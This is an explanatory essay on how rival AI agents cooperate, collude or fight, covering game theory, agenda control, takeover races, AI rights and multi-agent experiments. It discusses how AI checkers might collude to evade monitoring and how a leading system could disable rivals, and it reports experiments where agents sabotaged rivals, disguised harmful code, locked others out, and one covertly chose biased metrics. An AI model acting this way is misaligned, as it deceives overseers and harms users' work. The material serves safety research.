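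Real AI agents are much harder to read than these toy programs, because a language model consists of billions of numbers and nobody can prove much about what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes a workaround in which language models read the code and estimate what it would do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerge, so programs can be deceptive even when their code is readable.

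Transparency between rivals could therefore help them keep a truce on fake videos, but it could equally help them both stay silent about pensions. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI agents that are supposed to check one another, and they conclude that it matters how much such agents can learn about each other. In politics, it might be safer to let an auditor inspect the campaigns' agents than to let the campaigns inspect each other's.

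### Obstacles to lasting cooperation

The calculation of 0.5 assumed that each agent always knows what the other did. In a real campaign, an attack may come from anonymous accounts, and a supporter acting alone may look like the rival's agent. Let q be the chance that a peaceful round looks like an attack and sets off permanent retaliation, and let m be the chance that a real attack goes unnoticed. With the same payoffs, restraint then requires

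δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − q) − m).

If neither kind of error occurs, the threshold is again 0.5. If q is 0.1 and m is 0.6, it rises to 0.83. If m is 0.8 and q is still 0.1, it reaches 1, so no campaign that discounts the future at all will keep the truce.

False alarms also end truces that both sides wanted to keep. When q is 0.1, the first false alarm comes after ten rounds on average. That is ten months if the agents respond monthly, but only ten days if they respond daily and make mistakes at the same rate per round. So faster responses make a truce easier to sustain in theory, but may also make it shorter. A milder rule, such as retaliating for two rounds and then cooperating again, would let the truce recover but would also weaken the penalty for cheating.

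Collusion is harder to sustain with more participants. In the cartel formula, the temptation to cheat grows with the number of sellers, but the formula holds only if everyone can see who cheated. If one of eight lobbies in an anonymous consultation cheats, the other seven may not know whom to punish, and punishing everyone ends the cooperation.

Even two patient, well-informed agents may not settle on restraint, because the game has many equilibria. Permanent attack is always one of them, since neither agent gains by being the only one to stop. If the agents are patient enough, taking turns attacking is another, and it gives each an average of about 2.5. Duclaux and colleagues similarly found three groups of equilibria in the full-transparency version of the eight-program game. The programs always cooperated in one group and never did in another, and the third was a single equilibrium in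 which both cooperated in 11 of 18 encounters. Every population of programs that they simulated ended up cooperating, but political agents don't necessarily evolve that way.

Hammond and colleagues note that having several reasonable solutions can cause conflict. Two agents may both want a truce, but if one insists that it cover only personal attacks and the other insists that it also cover immigration, they may end up with no truce. Theorists have proposed principles for picking one solution, such as treating players in identical positions identically, but rival campaigns would first have to agree on the principle. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that it is contentious whether a "right" equilibrium can always be found.

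### Three agents and a majority vote

With two agents, nobody outside the truce can bid for one of its members. With three agents and majority rule, someone always can. Suppose three agents must divide 100 units of public money, and any two of them can pass a division:

| Division (agents 1, 2, 3) | Loses to | Agents who prefer the new division |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 40, 0) | (0, 50, 50) | 2 and 3 |
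| (0, 50, 50) | (40, 0, 60) | 1 and 3 |
| (40, 0, 60) | (55, 45, 0) | 1 and 2 |
| (55, 45, 0) | (0, 50, 50) | 2 and 3 |

The last row leads back to the second, so the votes can go round forever. No cleverer division would stop this. Whatever the division, at least one agent gets something, and the other two can take that share and split it between them. Loyalty to principals is part of the trouble here too, because each agent abandons its partner as soon as its principal would gain. (How language models actually behave in such coalitions is a question for experiments.)

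Cycles give power to whoever chooses what comes to a vote. Suppose the current division is (34, 33, 33) and agent 3 sets the agenda. It first proposes (0, 34, 66), which passes with the votes of agents 2 and 3, who both gain. It then proposes (1, 0, 99), which passes with the votes of agents 1 and 3, who both gain, leaving agent 3 with nearly everything after two votes.

McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that this is normal when policy has two or more dimensions, such as the levels of tax and defence spending. As *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) restates the theorem, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other unless some policy beats or ties with every other, which almost never happens. A single agenda setter could therefore reach almost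 any outcome, even one that is worse for everyone than some alternative. McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*.

The conclusion about agenda control depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the setter knows every voter's preferences and can hold as many votes as it likes. It also assumes that voters support whichever option they prefer at each vote, without considering later votes, and will switch for even the smallest gain.

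### How procedures create stability

Real legislatures rarely behave like this. In 1981 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast attributed this to procedures that limit which options members can vote between. For instance, a rule might allow amendments to only one budget line at a time. If three members want to spend 10, 20 and 60 on housing, and each prefers figures closer to their own, 20 is stable. The members who want 10 and 20 will block any increase, and those who want 20 and 60 will block any cut. Shepsle and Weingast called this a structure-induced equilibrium.

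They doubted that vote trading could provide the same stability. A trade has to cover many contingencies, so it takes a lot of work to write, and no court will enforce it. They also considered an objection they credited to William Riker, that members choose the procedures too, so the cycle could move from policies to rules. They replied that changing the rules often takes more than a simple majority, and that a failed attempt can bring retaliation from those in power. They added that McKelvey's model leaves out the effort and resources that making a proposal takes in practice.

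Feld and colleagues found limits on how far votes can move policy, even without special procedures. They draw every line with no more than half of the voters' preferred policies on either side. The smallest circle that touches all these lines, called the yolk, marks the political centre. If the yolk has radius r and the current policy is a distance d from its centre, k votes can move policy to at most d + 2kr from that centre. With r = 1 and d = 2, reaching a policy 20 units from the centre would take at least nine votes, and the proposals would have to swing wildly from one side to the other. But moving towards the centre never takes more than two votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most electorates, which would make extreme outcomes hard to reach.

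An agenda setter can get her favourite policy even when voters think ahead. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, studied a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. They proved that she gets her favourite policy from any starting point if there are enough rounds before the deadline and if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Dividing money meets this second condition, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule.

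To see how, suppose three voters currently have 20, 30 and 50, and the setter has nothing. Leaving out the token sums that she adds to win votes, far-sighted voters end up with these amounts:

| Rounds before the deadline | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With one round left, the setter gives voters 1 and 2 a token more than they have and takes the rest. With two rounds left, everyone knows that rejecting her proposal leads to the one-round outcome. Voters 1 and 3 each get a token more if the process goes on, so they let it continue, and voter 2 loses everything. With three rounds left, voters 2 and 3 do the same to voter 1. The voters foresee all of this but cannot commit to refusing.

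The setter's power depends on the deadline and on her being the only one who can make proposals. Ali and colleagues cite related models in which endless reconsideration severely weakens her. Their general result for money also doesn't cover rules that give any one voter a veto.

### What fast AI proposers would change

These theorems apply to AI agents whose preferences and voting rules match the assumptions, but they don't address AI specifically or how quickly anyone can draft a bill. Any claim that real AI agents would produce more instability is an inference.

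The inference is strongest where AI would make an assumption more realistic. An agent that studied voting records and speeches might estimate members' preferences well enough to plan a sequence of votes, and it could draft each new proposal within minutes of the last result. Drafting proposals this quickly would weaken one of Shepsle and Weingast's reasons for expecting stability, which is that making proposals takes effort.

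But a chain of majority votes can grow only as fast as the legislature votes. A legislature that has time for ten votes a day will still hold ten, however many bills its members' agents write. In Ali and colleagues' model of dividing money, speed would help the agenda setter only if the legislature would otherwise have had time for fewer than three rounds.

Many rival proposers also seem unlikely to cause more chaos than one. Feld and colleagues cite later work by McKelvey in which several forms of competition between proposers lead to policies near the centre. If so, the greater danger would be a single agent or colluding group that controls what comes to a vote.

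AI agents might make vote trades reliable. They could write the long contracts that Shepsle and Weingast thought would take too much effort, and if the agents also cast the votes, programs that check each other's code might enforce those contracts. In the example with the table, voters 1 and 2 could commit to reject every proposal and keep their 20 and 30. The same method would let any two of the three commit to a division that leaves the third with nothing.

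## Would many rival AI systems keep one another in check?

Most of the agents discussed so far have been loyal, and their conflicts came from their principals. But some powerful AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them. Some people have long hoped that many such systems would be safer than one, because they would restrain each other much as rival branches of government do.

James Madison made the political version of this argument in Federalist 51, in 1788. He wanted the officials in each branch of the American government to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The officials don't have to be good people, as long as they want to keep their own power.

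The same reasoning could apply to a multipolar scenario, a future in which several powerful AI systems exist and none dominates. The systems could keep one another in check without caring about people, as long as each stood to lose if another seized control. But they would have to avoid allying against people, differ enough to catch each other's faults, and remain roughly equal in power. Their rivalry would also have to avoid harming bystanders.

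### One system or ten

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The philosophers tentatively conclude that several systems are safer than one.

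Whether many systems are safer than one depends on how many friendly systems it takes to protect people. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65%. The chance of at least two is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 7%, which is lower than the 10% chance that a single system would be friendly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between systems. If such wars were likely enough, a single system might be safer.

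Having several systems could also protect against people who misuse AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers a head of state who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, and a company boss who builds hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. It advises developers to share their most advanced capabilities with several independent stakeholders. It also advises governments to buy military AI from several providers and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends that democratic countries share out data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain among themselves.

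Forethought considers the risk of a coup much higher with only one leading AI project, but still serious with several. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Having four suppliers of military AI would therefore offer little protection if one supplier's systems were enough for a coup and the other three's did not intervene.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

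The systems might also collude against people, but Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can readily prevent this. He considers systems that answer questions, such as whether a plan is safe, and treats each one as a possible conspirator. He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that these conditions hold. It is also easier if a plot can succeed without every system's help.

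A designer can reverse each of these conditions. This is much easier for an agency that uses AI systems to check submissions than for rival parties in an election:

| Condition | Checkers that one agency sets up | Agents of rival parties |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | As many as the agency pays for | Often only two with a large audience |
| Effect of one defector | A single objection alerts a human | A small party's objection may go unheard |
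| Similarity | The agency can mix developers and assign opposing tasks | Rivals may rent the same model |
| Communication | The agency can block it | Agents can read each other's public messages |
| Repetition | Each case can start without memory of the last | The same parties meet for years |
| Shared knowledge | Each checker sees only its own task | Much of the campaign is public |

Suppose the agency has twenty checkers, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting a plot to let a false submission through. The plot then has a 36% chance of staying secret. Drexler notes that designers have everyday reasons to build systems this way, since competing proposals improve quality and independent critics catch mistakes.

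*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that reprints this argument with remarks from 2025, extends the approach to large projects. AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, people choose between the plans, specialised agents carry them out, and other systems monitor the work. This structure could suit a ministry, but an election has no designer who could impose it on every campaign, so Drexler's argument is less reassuring for elections.

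### What the systems might have in common

Sceptics think this underestimates the systems' ability to collude. If twenty systems much cleverer than people would all gain by cooperating, they might find a way to do so that their designers did not foresee. They might not need to communicate, since each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to do the same. The programs that read each other's code work in a similar way. People couldn't join such a pact because they couldn't predict the systems well enough.

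Two systems with completely different goals could still make such a pact. Suppose each values sole control of the world at 100, human rule at 10, and control by the other system at 0. If they take over together and toss a coin for control, each can expect 50, so both prefer this to human rule. But a system that expects its partner to cheat, and puts its own chance of gaining control below 10%, would prefer human rule. People could also make human rule more attractive to a system by offering it more than 10.

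Nobody has shown which side is right about systems this capable. Drexler's case seems strongest for large groups of systems with narrow tasks and little memory, and weakest for a pair of systems with long-term plans.

Copies of one model may fail together without any plot. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how one unusual input can cause the same error in every copy, which then looks like well-checked agreement. The calculation for the twenty checkers assumed that they decide independently. If they are copies that always act alike, the plot stays secret 95% of the time instead of 36%, the same as with one checker. Likewise, ten copies of one superintelligence would have the same 10% chance of being friendly as a single system. Experiments can measure how alike copies are.

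Buying from several suppliers helps only if their systems are really different. Two suppliers that build on the same underlying model could pass on the same flaw or hidden loyalty.

### Giving AI systems a stake in the law

Legal rights are one way to offer AI systems more. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. At present an AI system is property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has a strong reason to shut it down, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by attacking.

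A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But people and AI systems could make many small trades, such as computing power for a cure for a disease. Each trade would benefit both sides, and a war would end all future trades.

War is also wasteful. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. When power is unequal, the weaker side can expect worse peace terms. If the AI side had a 90% chance of winning and war would destroy only 5% of resources, it could expect 85.5% from fighting. Peace would still be possible, but people could keep at most 14.5%.

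Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights such as voting, but point out that countries enforce the contracts of foreigners who cannot vote. They would not give AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves, or broad rights to privacy. They suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from investing in political influence or weapons.

Rights could backfire if AI systems used their wealth to become too powerful to control. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights could at worst delay conflict, because conflict without rights is almost certain with the systems whose behaviour rights would change. This reply depends on their model being right that conflict is almost certain. Even with rights, mutual attack remains a possible equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade would not restrain a system with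 nothing to fear or gain from people, and might not restrain many copies that coordinate easily.

### How long a balance could last

A system that improves itself quickly might overtake its rivals before they can respond. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race in which the leading system tries to disable every potential rival. Let A be the time it needs to prepare an attack, D the time the second system needs to prepare a defence, and L the time by which the second system lags behind. The leader wins if

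A < L + D.

In the model, if the second system is, for example, about 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence takes about 3 days, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag is about 15 days and an attack takes about 30 days, the leader's chance falls to about 0.3%. The time a system takes to become powerful doesn't matter, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

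Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several systems would be safer than one, but they argue provisionally that one will probably win. They think it fairly likely that a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, and that the lag is longer than the attack time. Either would be enough for the leader to win. Their evidence on defence comes from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But with enough investment, defenders may find nearly all the flaws, which would favour a balance. More competing developers would also favour a balance by shortening the lag.

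The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a "headwind" that might slow the leader, which would also shorten its rivals' lag. Forethought expects an opposing force, because the leading project could improve much faster than its rivals once AI systems surpass human experts at AI research. Sharing access widely would matter most at that point, but the leader would also have the most to gain by stopping.

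The inequality assumes that the leading system wants to attack as soon as it can. A system that profited from trade with its rivals might not want to, so a balance of power could last longer than the model implies.

### Rivalry that harms people without collusion

Even a lasting balance between rival AI systems might not protect people. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories. They avoid war by dividing the planet into sectors, but humanity dies out as the factories use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

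A slower story, "The Production Web", begins with software that helps managers run companies. Companies that let it make most of their decisions outcompete the others, and eventually they trade mainly among themselves. Regulators can't follow what these companies are doing. Countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind, and because goods are cheap, nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them.

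Critch's scenario ends the same way when he changes the details, such as having software replace engineers before managers or having banks automate instead of being bypassed. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who leads. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, adds that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the particular firms involved.

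The flooding of the regulator's inbox works the same way. If group A replaced its agent with a different model, the new one would have the same reason to flood. Critch's remedies, both of which he considers arguably necessary, are to give each system strong preferences against harming humanity and to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them. Some processes of this kind are useful, such as competition between private regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

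Commenters on the post objected that the stories describe ordinary failures of each system to serve its owner. If a company's AI chief executive really served the shareholders, it would warn them of the danger and secure food and water for them as energetically as it built factories. Competition may force companies to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds.

The answer in that discussion was that the owners themselves would give up control. A board might tell its AI chief executive to stop asking for approval because rival companies had stopped asking. The boards might all prefer to slow down together but fail to agree to do so.

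This dispute depends largely on how much keeping people involved slows a company's growth. Suppose a company that reinvests all its profits grows by 10% a year. A rival that pays 1% of its profits to its owners grows by 9.9%, and after 50 years it is only about 4% smaller. But if waiting for human approval cuts a company's growth to 5%, after 50 years it is a tenth of the size it would otherwise have been. The critics are right if serving people slows growth as little as the dividend does, but Critch's stories become more plausible if it slows growth as much as waiting for approval.

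Critch's text also supports the critics, because it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training, which suggests that the systems were never fully loyal. But his general point doesn't depend on disloyalty, since Sourbut and colleagues proved that even perfectly loyal agents can fail their principals. Their proof doesn't show that human extinction is likely.

### Gradual disempowerment

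Madison regarded the rivalry between branches as a backup. He wrote that the main control on government was its dependence on the people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence without any AI system seeking power or plotting with others.

States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and run offices, which gives governments a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would have less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI systems to write laws and explain them.

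The economy, culture and the state might be expected to correct one another, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- Influence can work against people as well as for them. The tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes.
- A remedy in one area can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and supports citizens who have lost their jobs, the citizens then depend on the state.
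- The same incentives to replace people with AI apply in all three areas at once.

In 2002, Bostrom described a related danger, that competition resembling evolution might slowly erode what people value. In *Superintelligence* he imagined an advanced civilisation in which nobody was conscious any longer, which he called "a Disneyland with no children".

This seriously challenges the balance-of-power argument, because rivalry between AI systems may speed up the replacement of people. But it depends on a long chain of changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and a gradual loss of human power. A war or economic collapse might interrupt both. People could also use AI to defend their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for citizens' interests.

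### Which premises can be tested

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how complex laws become. Increases in these measures wouldn't prove that people had lost influence, since AI might be helping them get what they want. A better test on the same list is whether elections and other democratic procedures still affect what governments do. If they still did in countries where AI did most of the state's work, that would count against the argument.

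Researchers could use simulations to test whether a harmful process depends on particular agents. They could replace the model in each role and see whether the outcome changes, then keep the models and change the rules. If Critch is right, changing the rules will affect the outcome more than replacing the models. Comparing companies that require human approval with similar ones that don't would help estimate how much the requirement costs a company, which is the central dispute between Critch and his critics.

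Researchers can measure how far developers lag behind one another and how quickly defenders repair software flaws. These are only rough substitutes for direct evidence about the race between attack and defence, because nobody has observed an attack that permanently disables every rival. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is also hard to test at full scale. A small experiment could check whether AI agents honour bargains more often when they can keep and spend what they earn, but it couldn't show what they would do if they could overpower people.

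Whether models make independent mistakes is easier to measure. Suppose two models each approve 10% of harmful documents. If their mistakes are independent, they will both approve 1% of harmful documents. If they both approve close to 10%, the second model adds almost no protection.

To test Drexler's claim, an experimenter could reward a group of AI systems for approving a false document, then change one of Drexler's conditions at a time and count how often a system reports the collusion. If today's systems failed to collude, that would be only weak evidence that more capable systems would fail too. If they colluded even with all of Drexler's conditions in place, that would be a strong reason not to rely on them.

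## Experiments with AI agents given incompatible goals

Theory shows that obedient agents can end up fighting when their principals want different things, but not what current language models do in that position. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, put several of them into the same dispute over a piece of software. (It also tested them for price-fixing and gullibility.)

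### Three agents and one program

In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python program, the server side of an application. Each copy had instructions to move it to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours. Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

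Each agent's progress hindered the others, even when it was only doing its job. Agents running on every model Anthropic tested quickly treated the others as deliberate obstructors, though an agent that found its work undone could have concluded that someone else had a conflicting assignment. They grew more aggressive in protecting their own work and sabotaging their rivals', and some disguised harmful code as another agent's. One copy of Mythos Preview wrote that shutting the others out might harm "real colleagues", then weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

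The theory of repeated games helps explain why restraint was so hard here. If more than half of peaceful rounds look like attacks, players cannot sustain a truce backed by the threat of permanent retaliation, however patient they are. The setup of this experiment almost ensured that ordinary work would look like an attack.

The incompatible instructions were a cooperation problem in Sourbut and colleagues' sense. The sabotage was also a control problem, because a person who asks an agent for a program in Rust has presumably not agreed to let it attack a colleague's work.

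### How the disputes ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by their endings:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Withdrawal: all but one agent refused to go on.
- Truce: all three agreed to stop, or agreed on some other way to settle the matter.
- No settlement: the dispute was still going when time ran out.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents wrote apologies to one another, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions clashed and asked for a human to decide.

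Anthropic doesn't conclude from these figures that more capable models cooperate better, although the figures seem to show this. Its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively, and some of these runs count as truces because the winner later reversed the lockout. A more capable agent can also use force sooner. The final state may be all that matters for a program that nobody needs until tomorrow. But if one lobby's agent locked out another's for an hour just before a consultation closed, a later truce would not restore the missing submissions.

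Some truces were also less fair than they looked. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, with the winner taking over the program. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up what their users had asked for.

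A hypothetical example shows why the appearance of neutrality mattered. Suppose control of the program is worth 100 to each agent, and a fight would destroy a fifth of that and give each an equal chance of winning. Fighting is then worth about 27 to each agent and a fair contest 33, so all three should accept the contest. If the chosen measures give Rust a 60% chance and the others 20% each, the contest is worth only 20 to the others. They would do better to fight, but they would know this only if they noticed the bias.

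Agents did not always work together well even when they shared a goal. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game over 12 hours, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of them made it into the game, often because they clashed with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while its agents shared files.

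### Failures that come from similarity

All the agents in each run of the language dispute were copies of one model. This is a problem in itself because copies often try the same thing at once, while people in the same situation tend to try different things. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their working copy of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

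Matching titles are harmless, but copies can also all make the same harmful choice. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. At 30 requests a second, just 23 programs would pass 2.4 million within an hour.

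The queue closely resembles the regulator's inbox. But its flooding is weak evidence that similarity between agents is itself a problem, because very different agents might also have flooded it if doing so was in each one's interest. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, and notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

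In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which cut everyone's reward. The agents acted alike, as the argument for cooperation between near-copies assumes, but that didn't prevent them from defecting. Similarity may not be the whole explanation, because agents that weren't copies could also defect together if they all knew which round was last.

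### Conformity and the size of a group

Agents can also become alike by copying one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how strongly agents do this. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, labelled with random letters. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' current choices and chose again. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them to agree.

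Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that m is 0.2 if 30 of 50 agents favour option A and 20 favour option B. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose A was close to

½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. With a lead of 0.2, an agent chooses A 60% of the time if β is 1 and 77% of the time if β is 3. If β is 0, it tosses a coin. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that line up with one another.

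A group reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. The threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β itself falls as the group grows, so at some size it drops below the threshold, and agreement then takes so long that in practice the group never reaches it. De Marzo and colleagues put this critical size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. When they let a group of 150 Llama agents split wherever its members disagreed, it kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to stay together.

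These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the more capable ones generally stayed in agreement in larger groups, so the limits for current models are probably higher. Other experiments found a different effect of size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) describes groups whose interactions could magnify or overturn their members' biases. City St George's, a university in London, reports in a summary of that research that larger groups became more predictable until they were virtually certain to settle on one word. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Whether large groups lose agreement may therefore depend on how the agents interact.

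The options meant nothing and no agent gained from either, so this was not a political dispute. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo said he would expect goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible if the agents share a goal, but the experiment didn't test agents whose goals conflict.

Two follow-up preprints test situations closer to politics. In one, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own began giving wrong answers when told that a group had chosen those answers. In the other, groups of 50 agents discussed topics such as environmental policy and could settle on positions that their members tended to reject individually. According to Dolan, a few agents that never changed their position could shift the whole group, which kept its new position after they left.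 If citizens' agents deliberated in this way, a lobby might need only a few such agents to change the result.

### A benchmark of one-off dilemmas

Anthropic tested only its own models, in one kind of dispute. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of situations, but in much less depth. They had GPT-5.1, a language model, turn suitable entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into short stories that each matched a simple two-player game. After filtering, 1,535 stories remained, on subjects such as military escalation and election manipulation. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice.

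Fifteen models each played both sides of every story, choosing once, without discussion. Cobben and colleagues counted a success when the two choices produced the highest combined payoff for the players. The average was 61%, but it varied greatly by game:

| Game | What makes it hard | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by attacking, whatever the other does | 47% | 2% and 98% |
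| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, but disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 36% and 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to agree but prefer different options | 47% | 23% and 68% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best for both but risky if the other side plays safe | 57% | 20% and 85% |
| Coordination | Both only need to pick the same option | 80% | 50% and 92% |
| No conflict | Nothing, as interests coincide | 100% | 96% and 100% |

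In the battle of the sexes game, the models agreed no more often than two players tossing coins, who would agree half the time. Parties that want a truce but disagree about its scope face the same problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%, so the choice of model mattered more than the game. Newer models weren't consistently better. Across all the games, GPT-4o scored 76% and the later GPT-5.2 scored 63%. Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and joint success, which fits Anthropic's more cautious interpretation of its own results.

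How the games were presented also affected the results. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, success in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, though some models hardly changed. When they gave the models only the payoffs, the models attacked in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. A campaign that gave its agent a table of expected votes instead of a description of the election might therefore get a more aggressive agent without asking for one. Shuffling the order of the options cut success in the coordination game by 10.5 percentage points, so some of the agreement there came from models picking the first option listed.

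Cobben and colleagues then added institutions that might help to the stories. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised success across six models from 62% to about 93%. This partly measures whether models follow recommendations, and real rivals would first have to agree on a mediator. Messages and binding contracts helped less on average, and they made outcomes worse in the game of chicken. Models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the share of disasters rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

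The headline figure should be interpreted with care. Each model played against a copy of itself, and success was 6 points lower on average when different models played each other. The benchmark also adds up only the two players' payoffs, so it would count the two parties' silence about pensions as a success.

### Wikipedia's bots

Long before language models, simple editing programs with separate owners, called bots, were undoing one another's edits on Wikipedia. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) measured how often this happened in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over the ten years, while the average human editor undid other humans' edits three times. Some of the exchanges between bots lasted for years.

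Tsvetkova and colleagues cautioned that bots make many more edits than people, and that undoing others' work made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. Most of the disagreement involved links between language editions, whose naming rules differed. They suggested that the disagreement arose because people created bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

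Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined cases where bots undid each other's edits and disputed that most were conflict. In one case, a human editor changed the spaces around a dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updated an old link to match. Seven months later, another editor changed the title back, and a second bot updated the link again. This was recorded as the second bot undoing the first bot's work, but both were doing the same job with exactly the same code.

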